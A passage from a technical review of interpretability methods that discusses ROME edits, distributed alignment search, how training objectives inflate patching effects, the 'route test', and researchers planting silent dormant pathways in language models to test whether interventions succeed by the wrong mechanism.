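where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $u$ lies in the nullspace of $W_{out}$. The first term makes the intervention write along $a$, as ROME does. The second has no effect on what the intervention writes, so one can choose it freely to make $v^{\top}h$ track what ROME measures with $b$. The mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction works in the same way, with one part supplying the signal and the other passing it on.

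In the small network, $v = (-1, 2)$ does this. It turns the hidden state $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$, and the output is again 5. This vector has length 2.24, and with a vector of length one, the same intervention could raise the output to at most 2.

Makelov and colleagues computed such imitations for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the imitations closely matched the original edits. The rewrite scores were similar, $v$ pointed in nearly the same direction as $b$, and the total disturbance to the layer's output was about the same. ROME's success in these layers needs explaining because they come after the layers where tracing effects peaked.

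When the researchers removed $u$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. Since $u$ doesn't change what the intervention writes, the signal that identified the subject must have come mainly from the nullspace, which doesn't affect the unedited layer's output. The rest of $v$ may still have had some effect, because the score measures the absolute change in probability. A false answer's probability could rise ninefold, from 0.0001 to 0.0009, and the score would be only 0.0008.

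### Turning Paris into Rome with one direction

Makelov and colleagues also searched, without using ROME, for patches that change facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts of the same kind, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (base) and "The Colosseum is in" (source), they used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activation of an MLP layer. Patching along this direction could change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when they patched only the row-space part of the direction, and replacing the layer's whole hidden activation had almost no effect on the logit difference.

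Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. A direction trained this way would probably not work for other facts. Training on one pair also can't distinguish an interesting high-level model from a trivial one that always returns the source's answer. They expect many directions to fit the trivial model.

Both points are right, and they rule out any claim that these directions represent "the city a landmark is in". They also limit what the experiment shows about DAS as researchers should use it. A direction in this layer has 6,400 entries, and the search only had to produce one answer for one pair, so it was easy to find a direction that worked. The name-position direction was tested on new sentences but changed only 4% of answers. The fact directions did change answers, but they were not tested on new facts. So neither experiment produced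 a misleading MLP direction that both generalizes and regularly changes the answer.

The objections do not explain why whole-layer patching failed. If the layer held an answer that the rest of the network simply output, replacing its whole activation with the source's should have produced the source's answer too. The results still support a narrower conclusion, that patching one direction can change a fact at a layer where patching the whole activation has little effect. This doesn't prove that the layer contributes nothing, since several layers may recall a fact together, with each having little effect alone.

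The link to ROME also holds whether or not a direction generalizes, because a ROME edit concerns one fact by design and the algebra does not depend on generalization. The link holds in reverse too. For any patch along one direction, Makelov and colleagues construct a rank-one edit that makes the same change at the patched token, using the base activation as the key and the patched output as the value. Although the edit also acts at all other tokens, replacing the patches with these edits made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

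### A working edit is not evidence of storage

Researchers use a patch to explain how the unmodified network computes its answer, so the patch fails if it works through a route that the network does not use. An edit is only meant to change the network, and Makelov and colleagues accept that it may do this well through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

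If an edit overrides a fact instead of replacing it, the old fact should still be recoverable. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by training a single mask on thousands of edits. The mask sets selected entries of an edited matrix to zero to restore the original answer. In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the entries made the original answer more probable than the new one for 82% of ROME edits it had not been trained on, compared with 0.2% without the mask. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure for new edits ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask could not have memorized the original answers for these new edits, so the models must still have contained them.

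Holmov and colleagues traced the edits' effect mainly to attention. The edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers pass on and which outweighs the original answer. Later MLP layers behave much as before. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They think this is why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. The experiment does not show where the original fact is stored, because a rank-one change also leaves most of the edited matrix's content intact.

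The same problem affects other claims of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca, using the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector at each of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at random heads usually did not. This difference is not good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness, because the vectors came from the same activations used to select the heads. When Wang and Veitch optimized the edits directly, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were also as effective, though none of the five had activations that separated true from false answers well.

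In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) found that causal tracing chose better layers for editing facts than chance did, but a gradient-based method usually chose better layers than tracing. They also found that one fixed layer per model is often nearly as good as the best layer for each fact. On Meng and colleagues' dataset, rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 98.7% with a fixed layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact, although the gap was 6.4 points on another dataset. The good layers differed between models but varied little between datasets.

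How closely tracing effects match editing success can also differ between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 for LLaDA and 0.33 for Dream. In Dream, edits worked well in many layers where tracing effects were already falling. The 0.98 compares layers with each other, while the −0.13 from Hase and colleagues compares facts within one layer, so the two results do not contradict each other.

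Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, uses it to justify its choice of layers for six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does the same for Gemma-2-2B but also compares how well edits work in eight ranges of layers, which is a more direct way to choose.

Interventions can be evidence of storage if they work at one site and fail at others. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports such a case in a model with a built-in memory made of separate components, called experts. When the model recalled a fact, a single expert supplied 93 to 98% of the weight in the memory lookup. Intervening on that expert controlled the answer, while intervening on other experts left recall intact. The researchers also checked whether the model used the same expert when the fact was one step in a two-step question, because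 only then would editing that expert also change conclusions that depend on the fact.

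## How the training objective inflates a learned effect

In the name-position experiment, patching one learned direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream moved the answer further than replacing the whole stream did, even though the whole stream contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in published results. Using whole-state patching as the reference, they attributed most of the excess to the training objective rather than the network. Whole-state patching learns nothing, so it can only pass on what the network computed at the site. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction holds a variable, although researchers have ranked methods by the size of their effects.

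### A benchmark where one direction beats the whole state

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. Each task has pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The researchers patched one direction from the source sentence into the base sentence. Let $z$ be the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. The score is the change in $z$ that the patch causes. For each method, they took the best-scoring part of the sentence in each layer and averaged over layers.

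In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe's direction, 3.17 for the difference between the two classes' mean activations, and 0.03 for a random direction. DAS also scored higher than whole-state patching, which Arora and colleagues had described as "a significantly more expressive intervention than any methods we tested". Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state score was between 2.1 and 3.1 across the nine model sizes in the benchmark.

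Some of the largest gaps come from models that can't do the task. Pythia-14m should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", and "The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "never". It was right 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching scored 0.10, and a shift of that size multiplies the odds of the source's answer by 1.1. DAS scored 5.50, which corresponds to multiplying them by about 245. Gradient descent found directions that make the model seem to distinguish the two sentences, although it hardly does.

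To control for this problem, Arora and colleagues replaced the right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", retrained each method and subtracted its new score from its original score. By this measure, which they call selectivity, the probe did better than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more. In Pythia-1b, for example, the probe scored 4.24 and DAS scored 3.34. They concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from using the model's outputs during training. But selectivity corrects the score for a task and, unlike whole-state patching at a particular site, can't show whether the network itself produces the effect there.

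### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the activation. To first order, meaning that we treat $z$ as a linear function of the activation over this distance, replacing the whole state changes $z$ by $w\cdot\Delta$. Patching along a unit vector $d$ moves the activation by $(d\cdot\Delta)\,d$, so it changes $z$ by

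$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement along $d$, and the second is how far the two runs differ along $d$. If $d_1, \dots, d_D$ are directions at right angles that together span the whole space, their effects add up to the whole-state effect:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} e(d_j) = w\cdot\Delta.$$

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

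Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the two runs differ. The direction with the largest effect bisects the angle between $\Delta$ and $w$.

| Patch | $w\cdot d$ | $d\cdot\Delta$ | Effect | Change in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along (0.92, 0.38) | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.207 | (0.85, 0.35) |
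| Along (−0.38, 0.92) | 0.54 | −0.38 | −0.207 | (0.15, −0.35) |
| Whole state | | | 1 | (1, 0) |

The two runs have the same second coordinate, but the first patch increases it by 0.35. The second patch has a negative effect only because it reverses this increase. The negative effect is not evidence that the network contains a second mechanism working against the answer, or that the first direction has avoided one.

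If we change the gradient to $w = (0, 1)$, the whole-state effect is 0, but patching along the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, $(0.71, 0.71)$, has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant-pathway case that Makelov and colleagues described, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Ordinary inflation has the same geometry and differs only in the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$.

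To find the largest effect in general, let $\theta$ be that angle and consider a direction in the plane of the two vectors, at an angle $\varphi$ from $\Delta$. Its effect is

$$\lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi\cos(\theta-\varphi) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\big(\cos\theta+\cos(2\varphi-\theta)\big).$$

This is greatest at $\varphi = \theta/2$, where it equals

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

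Moving the patched direction out of the plane spanned by $w$ and $\Delta$ only weakens the effect. If the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$ is below 90 degrees, the maximum effect is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole-state effect, which is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees. The maximum exceeds the whole-state effect unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

A learned direction has to work for many pairs of inputs, each with its own $w_i$ and $\Delta_i$. Its mean effect over $n$ pairs is

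$$\frac1n\sum_i (w_i\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta_i) = d^{\top}Md, \qquad M = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\big(w_i\Delta_i^{\top}+\Delta_i w_i^{\top}\big).$$

The matrix $M$ is symmetric, so it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, and patching along each one has a mean effect equal to its eigenvalue. Patching along any direction has a mean effect between the smallest eigenvalue and the largest, $\lambda_1$. The eigenvalues sum to the mean effect of patching the whole state. In the first example, the eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

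With many pairs, patching the best single direction can also have a smaller effect than replacing the whole state. If $w$ and $\Delta$ are both $(1, 0)$ for one pair and both $(0, 1)$ for another, replacing the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any one direction has an average effect of 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz saw this in the name-completion task with twenty different names, where each pair of names needs its own direction. No single direction matched the effect of replacing the whole state in any model, but DAS with 16-dimensional subspaces exceeded that effect in every model.

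### What each objective rewards

The network and the inputs limit the effects a learned direction can have, and the training objective determines which of these it will have. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, reaches zero only when the patched model gives the source input's answer a probability of 1. Models rarely reach that probability on ordinary inputs, so the loss still rewards a larger effect after the patch has moved the output as far as the source input would. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives *effect-seeking*.

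A *target-aimed* objective is lowest when the patch has a chosen effect. One example is the squared error between the patch's effect and the effect of replacing the whole input. Probes and differences of means have *representation-only* objectives, which depend on the activations and class labels but not on the result of any patch, so they cannot favour a direction for its large effect.

Bao and colleagues proposed CDAS in 2026 as an alternative to training with cross-entropy. It performs the same swap as DAS but trains it to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token on the source input. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.4 after the source sentence, a patch that raises this to 0.9 would lower the cross-entropy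 but increase the CDAS loss. Bao and colleagues were mainly interested in steering models. They argue that maximising an answer's probability encourages overfitting, and they call their target "a weaker but more faithful supervision signal".

### The last state before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz first compared the objectives at the *readout*, the last layer's output at the last token. Only a rescaling step and the matrix that produces the logits come after it, so replacing the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. They call this the total effect, $T$, and use it as their unit.

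They studied 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each combination of a task and a model was one case, and 1,168 cases had enough test pairs and a clearly positive $T$. In each case, they trained single directions with several objectives from the same random starting points.

With cross-entropy, DAS had a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss with target $T$, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. CDAS had medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. CDAS matches the source run exactly if one direction can reproduce that run for every pair. Otherwise, a close match over the whole vocabulary doesn't guarantee the right difference between two particular answers. Since the starting points and the kind of swap were the same, changing the loss was enough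 to remove most of the excess over $T$.

The geometry also predicted how large the excess could become. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the mean change in the activation and the gradient was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle on the training pairs before learning any direction. In thirteen of the models, this angle predicted the largest effect any single direction had on the test pairs, with a median error of 2 to 6% per model. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where the linear approximation fails because the model limits the size of its logits.

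In 28 cases, a direction with a clearly larger effect than $T$ existed but training with cross-entropy did not find one. All but one of these cases came from tasks in which the base's answer was always "ever". The models already gave "ever" a probability of less than 1%. Lowering that probability further can raise $z$ a lot, but it hardly changes the probability of the source's answer, so it barely lowers the cross-entropy loss. These failures fit the claim that the loss selects the effect.

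Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS exceeds $T$ because it isolates the variable better. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the subject noun can change as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If the whole state also carries the noun difference, and that difference pushes the output back, a direction that leaves it out would rightly have a larger effect. On new pairs in which only the number changed, DAS still exceeded $T$ in all 84 cases, with per-model medians between 1.20 and 2.14 times $T$, about the same as on the original pairs.

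Testing on new inputs does not remove the excess either, because a direction can overshoot in the same way on every input. DAS exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases with two names on name-completion templates not used in training.

The excess shows up in interchange intervention accuracy only some of the time. At the readout, whole-state patching is exactly as accurate as the network is on the source inputs. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded $T$. This may explain why Sutter and colleagues saw linear maps score higher than the network's accuracy on the task. When whole-state patching already gets every pair right, accuracy cannot go any higher, even if a learned direction moves the output too far.

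### Redirecting attention

At earlier sites, replacing the state at one token leaves other tokens as they were in the base run, so the whole-state effect usually differs from $T$ and must be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to a billion parameters, for every part of the sentence at every second layer, in up to 78 tasks per model. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could affect. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times $T$.

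One example is the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which Qwen2.5-0.5B completes with "great" or "terrible". The source is a negative version of the same review. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, replacing the whole state moved the answer by $0.09T$, but patching only the direction found by DAS moved it by $0.86T$.

Most of this difference came from attention. A head at the last token gives "cherished" an attention score. Let $a$ be the gradient of that score with respect to the activation at "cherished". To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a\cdot\Delta$, while patching along $d$ changes it by $(a\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$. This is the earlier formula with $a$ in place of $w$, so a direction can raise the score even if $a\cdot\Delta$ is zero. The head then copies more from a token that would otherwise get little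 attention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by repeating each patch with all later attention weights frozen at their values in the unpatched base run. At "cherished", the effect of the DAS direction fell from $0.86T$ to $0.09T$. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

The direction at "cherished" also worked mainly one way. In one training run, it raised attention to the verb and changed the answer when the source review was negative, but when the two reviews swapped roles, it moved the answer by only 0.03 times $T$. A direction that held the review's sentiment should work both ways.

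Inside the network, too, the size of the effect depended on the target. Training with squared error toward $T$ produced effects that typically exceeded the whole-state effect by 0.09 times $T$, nearly as much as with cross-entropy. Training with the same loss toward the site's own whole-state effect produced an effect close to that target. A direction can also exceed the whole-state effect without training. Outside the name-completion tasks, the difference of means and the mean gradient had total effects of 0.88 and 0.93 times the whole-state total, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times that total.

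### The route test

A site can matter only in combination with another. If two words both express a negative opinion, for example, replacing one may do little until the other has changed as well. Comparing a learned direction with the whole state at its site alone could then be unfair to the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this in their *route test*, which proceeds as follows:

1. Patch the learned direction on test pairs and measure its effect $e$.
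2. On training pairs, replace the whole state at the site alone. Then replace it together with each other part of the sentence in the same layer, and subtract the effect of replacing that other part alone. Keep whichever setting gives the site its largest effect.
3. Measure the whole-state effect in that setting on test pairs. This is $G^*$, the effect in the site's best context.
4. Patch the learned direction again with later attention weights frozen.
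5. Compute 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test pairs.

If $G^*$ is clearly above zero, the researcher reports the ratio $e/G^*$ and attributes any excess to the choice of direction. If $G^*$ is not clearly above zero but both $e$ and $e - G^*$ are, the site is *off-route* for that direction, meaning the patch works where the network shows no significant effect of its own. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the network uses the site. The test needs at most five patched runs per test pair, not counting the search for the best context, and can be applied to a direction found by any method.

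The table shows it applied to six sites in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first five are from the film review, and the last is from the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". Effects are in multiples of $T$.

| Site | DAS direction | Whole state, best context | Share of the DAS effect removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
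| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 12% |

The last two sites are off-route. At "sweet" in layer 2, the direction has less effect than the whole state. This is not a fault, because $G^*$ may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another site.

Across the six models, 4,300 sites were off-route for cross-entropy DAS. Most of the effects at these sites were small, with a median of $0.04T$, but one in ten was above $0.43T$. Freezing attention removed three quarters of the total effect across these sites.

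Target-aimed training did not solve this problem. Of the 4,630 sites where $G^*$ was not clearly above zero, cross-entropy produced off-route effects at 4,300, the squared error aimed at $T$ at 4,354, and CDAS at 3,720. The squared error and CDAS both take their target from the complete source run, and a site that contributes nothing shouldn't reproduce that run's output. CDAS prevents most overshooting at the readout, but a successful CDAS direction is still not evidence that the network uses the site.

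An off-route patch need not be unusually large, because patching along one direction never moves an activation further than replacing the whole activation would. Interventions still often push activations outside their normal range, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025).

The route test also does not settle the argument about illusions, because a patch that separates two cancelling signals would look off-route too. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that later layers receive only the net effect, which is close to zero at these sites. This is a good argument that ordinary outputs do not depend on what the site holds, but it does not rule out the latent structure that Wu and colleagues would see where two signals cancel.

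### Published results after the comparison

In CausalGym's published scores, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS exceeded whole-state patching in 251 of the 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other six methods did so in 112 of 1,740. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and the source, and so read the wrong tokens in 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this error in five models, the difference-of-means score on those tasks rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and probes reached similar levels. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as whole-state patching. The corrected results match the theory well, because DAS, the only method whose objective rewards a larger effect, is also the only one that consistently exceeds whole-state patching.

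DAS's lead came from a larger effect, not from finding better sites. The researchers tested this by rebuilding the benchmark's layer-by-layer maps in six models. At the sites where DAS scored highest, $G^*$ was about as large as the whole-state effect at the best site in the same layer.

The comparison leaves some of Arora and colleagues' DAS findings intact. They studied how Pythia-1b chooses "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "some" after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". Their map suggested that information about the negation moves from the first word to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. Training checkpoints suggested that the model acquired this path in stages, with "has" becoming important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000. In the rebuilt map of the fully trained model, whole-state patching had its largest effects at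 the same words in the same order.

But DAS also had a strong effect at the first word long after the information had left that position. From layer 6 onward, the direction DAS learned there moved the answer by 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$, whereas whole-state patching moved it by at most 0.06 times $T$, even in its best context. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the DAS effect. Someone who trusted the size of the learned effect would conclude that the negation was still at the first word in those layers.

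Another published score above 100% turned out to be less certain. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues trained a DAS direction to raise a logit difference, an objective that rewards larger effects. In Pythia-1.4b the direction scored 109.8%, while whole-state patching scores exactly 100% because their code patches every token position in a layer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, the direction scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4%. The intervals included 100% in six of the seven models they tested and lay below it in the seventh. The code also trains the direction at the adjective alone but applies it at every position, so the objective does not directly reward the published effect.

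### What matching the whole state leaves open

More than one direction can have the whole-state effect, so matching that effect does not identify the right direction. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the direction of the change and the direction of the gradient, $(0.71, 0.71)$, both have exactly the whole-state effect. So does the "illusory" direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network. If a researcher trains a direction to match the whole-state effect, a match is no evidence that the direction holds the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is that of the variable.

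The theory is also less accurate inside the network than at the readout. It ranked sites by their excess only moderately well, with a mean rank correlation of 0.62. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The route test compares measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the theory, but it can miss an effect that requires changing three or more parts of the sentence together. It also patches only the last token of each part. Within the network, the study covers only single directions, and it covers only three tasks in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the models were instruction-tuned.

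Also, whole-state patching is a suitable reference only when the high-level model predicts the source's own answer. In the addition example, replacing the whole state gives the source's sum, which is usually not what swapping a + b should give. In RAVEL, whole-state patching fails on the pairs where an attribute should stay the same, so a subspace that scores higher on those pairs may really have separated the attributes.

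## Detecting the right answer by the wrong mechanism

A swap that works through a dormant pathway can have as large an effect as replacing the whole state, so researchers can't tell from the size of the effect which pathway produced the answer. To find out, they have to compare the network's later computation after a swap with its computation on ordinary inputs.

### States that no input produces

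A subspace swap combines parts of two activations, and the combination may not occur on any input. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The source (1, 0) and the base (0, 1) are both on its edge. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that coordinate swaps always stay inside the region of ordinary activations only if every combination of the coordinates' ordinary values also occurs. Real variables often don't meet this condition. In the RAVEL example, giving Paris the country of Tokyo but keeping its continent probably creates a state that no sentence about a city would produce.

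In a strict sense, almost any edited activation is unnatural. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, steering a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so ordinary activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a fixed shift would move one point onto another only by coincidence. But by this standard, an activation that differs from an ordinary one in the tenth decimal place is also unnatural. The theorem doesn't establish whether later layers would process the two differently.

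Whole-state patching puts an ordinary activation at the site, but the rest of the network is still processing the base input. Suppose the output is $m \times r$, where $m$ comes from the patched component and $r$ from everything else, and both are 1 on the source and 0 on the base. Copying $m$ from the source into the base run leaves the output at 0, so the component seems irrelevant. Copying $m$ from the base into the source run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the same component seems essential. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two effects an interaction. They prove that it disappears if later layers respond linearly between the two runs, and that the limit on its size grows with the distance between the runs. In GPT-2 Small, the two experiments ranked attention heads almost identically on agreement prompts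 that differed in one word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task with unrelated names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from their ordinary distribution. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two conditions' average activations, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions. They also tested Boundless DAS on the Alpaca price task. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For every method, the edited activations were further from the ordinary ones than a comparable set of ordinary activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods or the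 conclusions drawn from them.

A departure is *harmless* to a claim about a network's behaviour if the later computation ignores it. Let $\psi$ be that computation and $v$ the departure. The condition is that

$$\psi(x+v) = \psi(x)$$

for every ordinary activation $x$ in question. The nullspace of a weight matrix satisfies it, but so can directions that the network does use. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of a variable $b$, which is 1 whenever another variable $a$ is low and 3 whenever $a$ is high. Swapping $b$ from a low-$a$ input into a high-$a$ input produces a high $a$ with $b = 1$, a combination that never occurs. The sign of $b$ is still positive, so the output doesn't change, and the researcher can still claim to have found the direction that holds $b$.

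A departure is *pernicious* if it makes an intervention work through computation that is absent from ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Its input is a vector $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, and it has three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
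\end{aligned}$$

The model answers "A" if the sum of its first two units is positive and "B" otherwise. Class A contains the activations (1, 0, 1, 0), where the first unit is active, and (0, 1, 1, 0), where the second is. Class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), where neither of these units is active.

The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class-B activation changes the answer to "A".

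| Class-B activation | After adding the mean difference | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Counting successes would not distinguish these two. The first comes entirely from the third unit, which is inactive on all four ordinary inputs. The second produces exactly the same hidden state as (1, 0, 1, 0), although the activation before that state is just as unnatural as in the first.

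Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary class-A activations and checking whether the network still gives the same answer. In this network the answer changes, which they take as confirmation that the first success depended on the departure from ordinary activations. But this check would also reject the second success, because a network doesn't always treat an average of ordinary activations as ordinary. The nearest mixture in both cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A activations, which the network assigns to class B.

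A pernicious departure can also change only the answers that weren't tested. If the example is extended to include a third class, C, the first patched activation gives "A" until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then gives "C". In ordinary runs, no context value below 1 leads to "C". A researcher who tested only context values up to 0.75 would miss the switch to "C".

### Training swaps to stay close to ordinary states

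One way to reduce the risk is to penalise unnatural activations while learning the swap. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, had introduced a suitable loss for a different purpose, comparing an artificial network with a system in which researchers cannot intervene, such as a brain. For each swap, the researcher collects ordinary activations from inputs that already have the variable values the patched state should have. Their average, $h_{CL}$, is the *counterfactual latent* vector. For the patched activation $\hat h$, the loss is

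$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

Grant and colleagues added a multiple of this loss to the usual DAS objective on the Alpaca task. When this multiple was small, the patched activations moved closer to the ordinary distribution and IIA did not fall.

They also tried a version of the counterfactual-latent loss that applies only within the learned subspaces, on a small classifier with ten classes defined by two features. Replacing the usual objective with this loss reduced the earth mover's distance along the two features from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% with either objective. The benefit was clearer when they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing, because the subspaces learned with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the earth mover's distance during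 training explained 73% of the variance in IIA on the new classes.

The loss needs ordinary inputs with the right combination of values. Few of the existing Alpaca prompts qualified, so the researchers had to generate new ones, and no such input would exist for a city in both Japan and Europe. The loss also penalises harmless departures as much as harmful ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller departure can still activate a dormant pathway, and that they have no general method for telling which departures are harmful.

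### Pathways planted on purpose

Testing such a method requires interventions whose true cause is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen obtained them by adding dormant pathways to pretrained models. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

One task was to choose a pronoun, as in "The king from Paris said that", which should continue with "he". The other was subject–verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet", which should continue with "are". The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1. They intervened on the residual stream at the subject or the last token.

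They planted 24 units in an MLP layer two or four layers after the site. If $x$ is that layer's input at the last token, a unit with direction $u$ has the activation

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^{\top}x - b),$$

where $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u^{\top}x$ on any benchmark prompt. Every unit is therefore silent on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. Half the directions are ones along which ordinary inputs vary a lot, so a swap that overshoots can activate the unit. Ordinary inputs hardly vary along the others. The four families of pathway differ in what an active unit does.

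| Family | Effect of an active unit |
|---|---|
| Silent | It writes directly towards one of the answers or a random word |
| Hijack | It drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer |
| Distributed | It spreads the same drive over 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | It spreads the drive over 128 neurons but keeps each within its ordinary range |

In the first three families, individual neurons either activate when they are normally silent or take values outside their usual range. In the in-range family, only the combination of their values is unusual.

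Liu and Chen labelled an intervention by running it with the planted pathways on and then off. If a patch makes the model favour "she" by 4 logits with the pathways on and by 1.5 with them off, the pathways supply more than half the margin, and the intervention is *pathway-dominated*. If the model favours "he" with the pathways off, the patch is a *wrong-mechanism success*, because it produces the predicted answer, "she", only when the pathways are on.

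### Distance at the site is a poor guide

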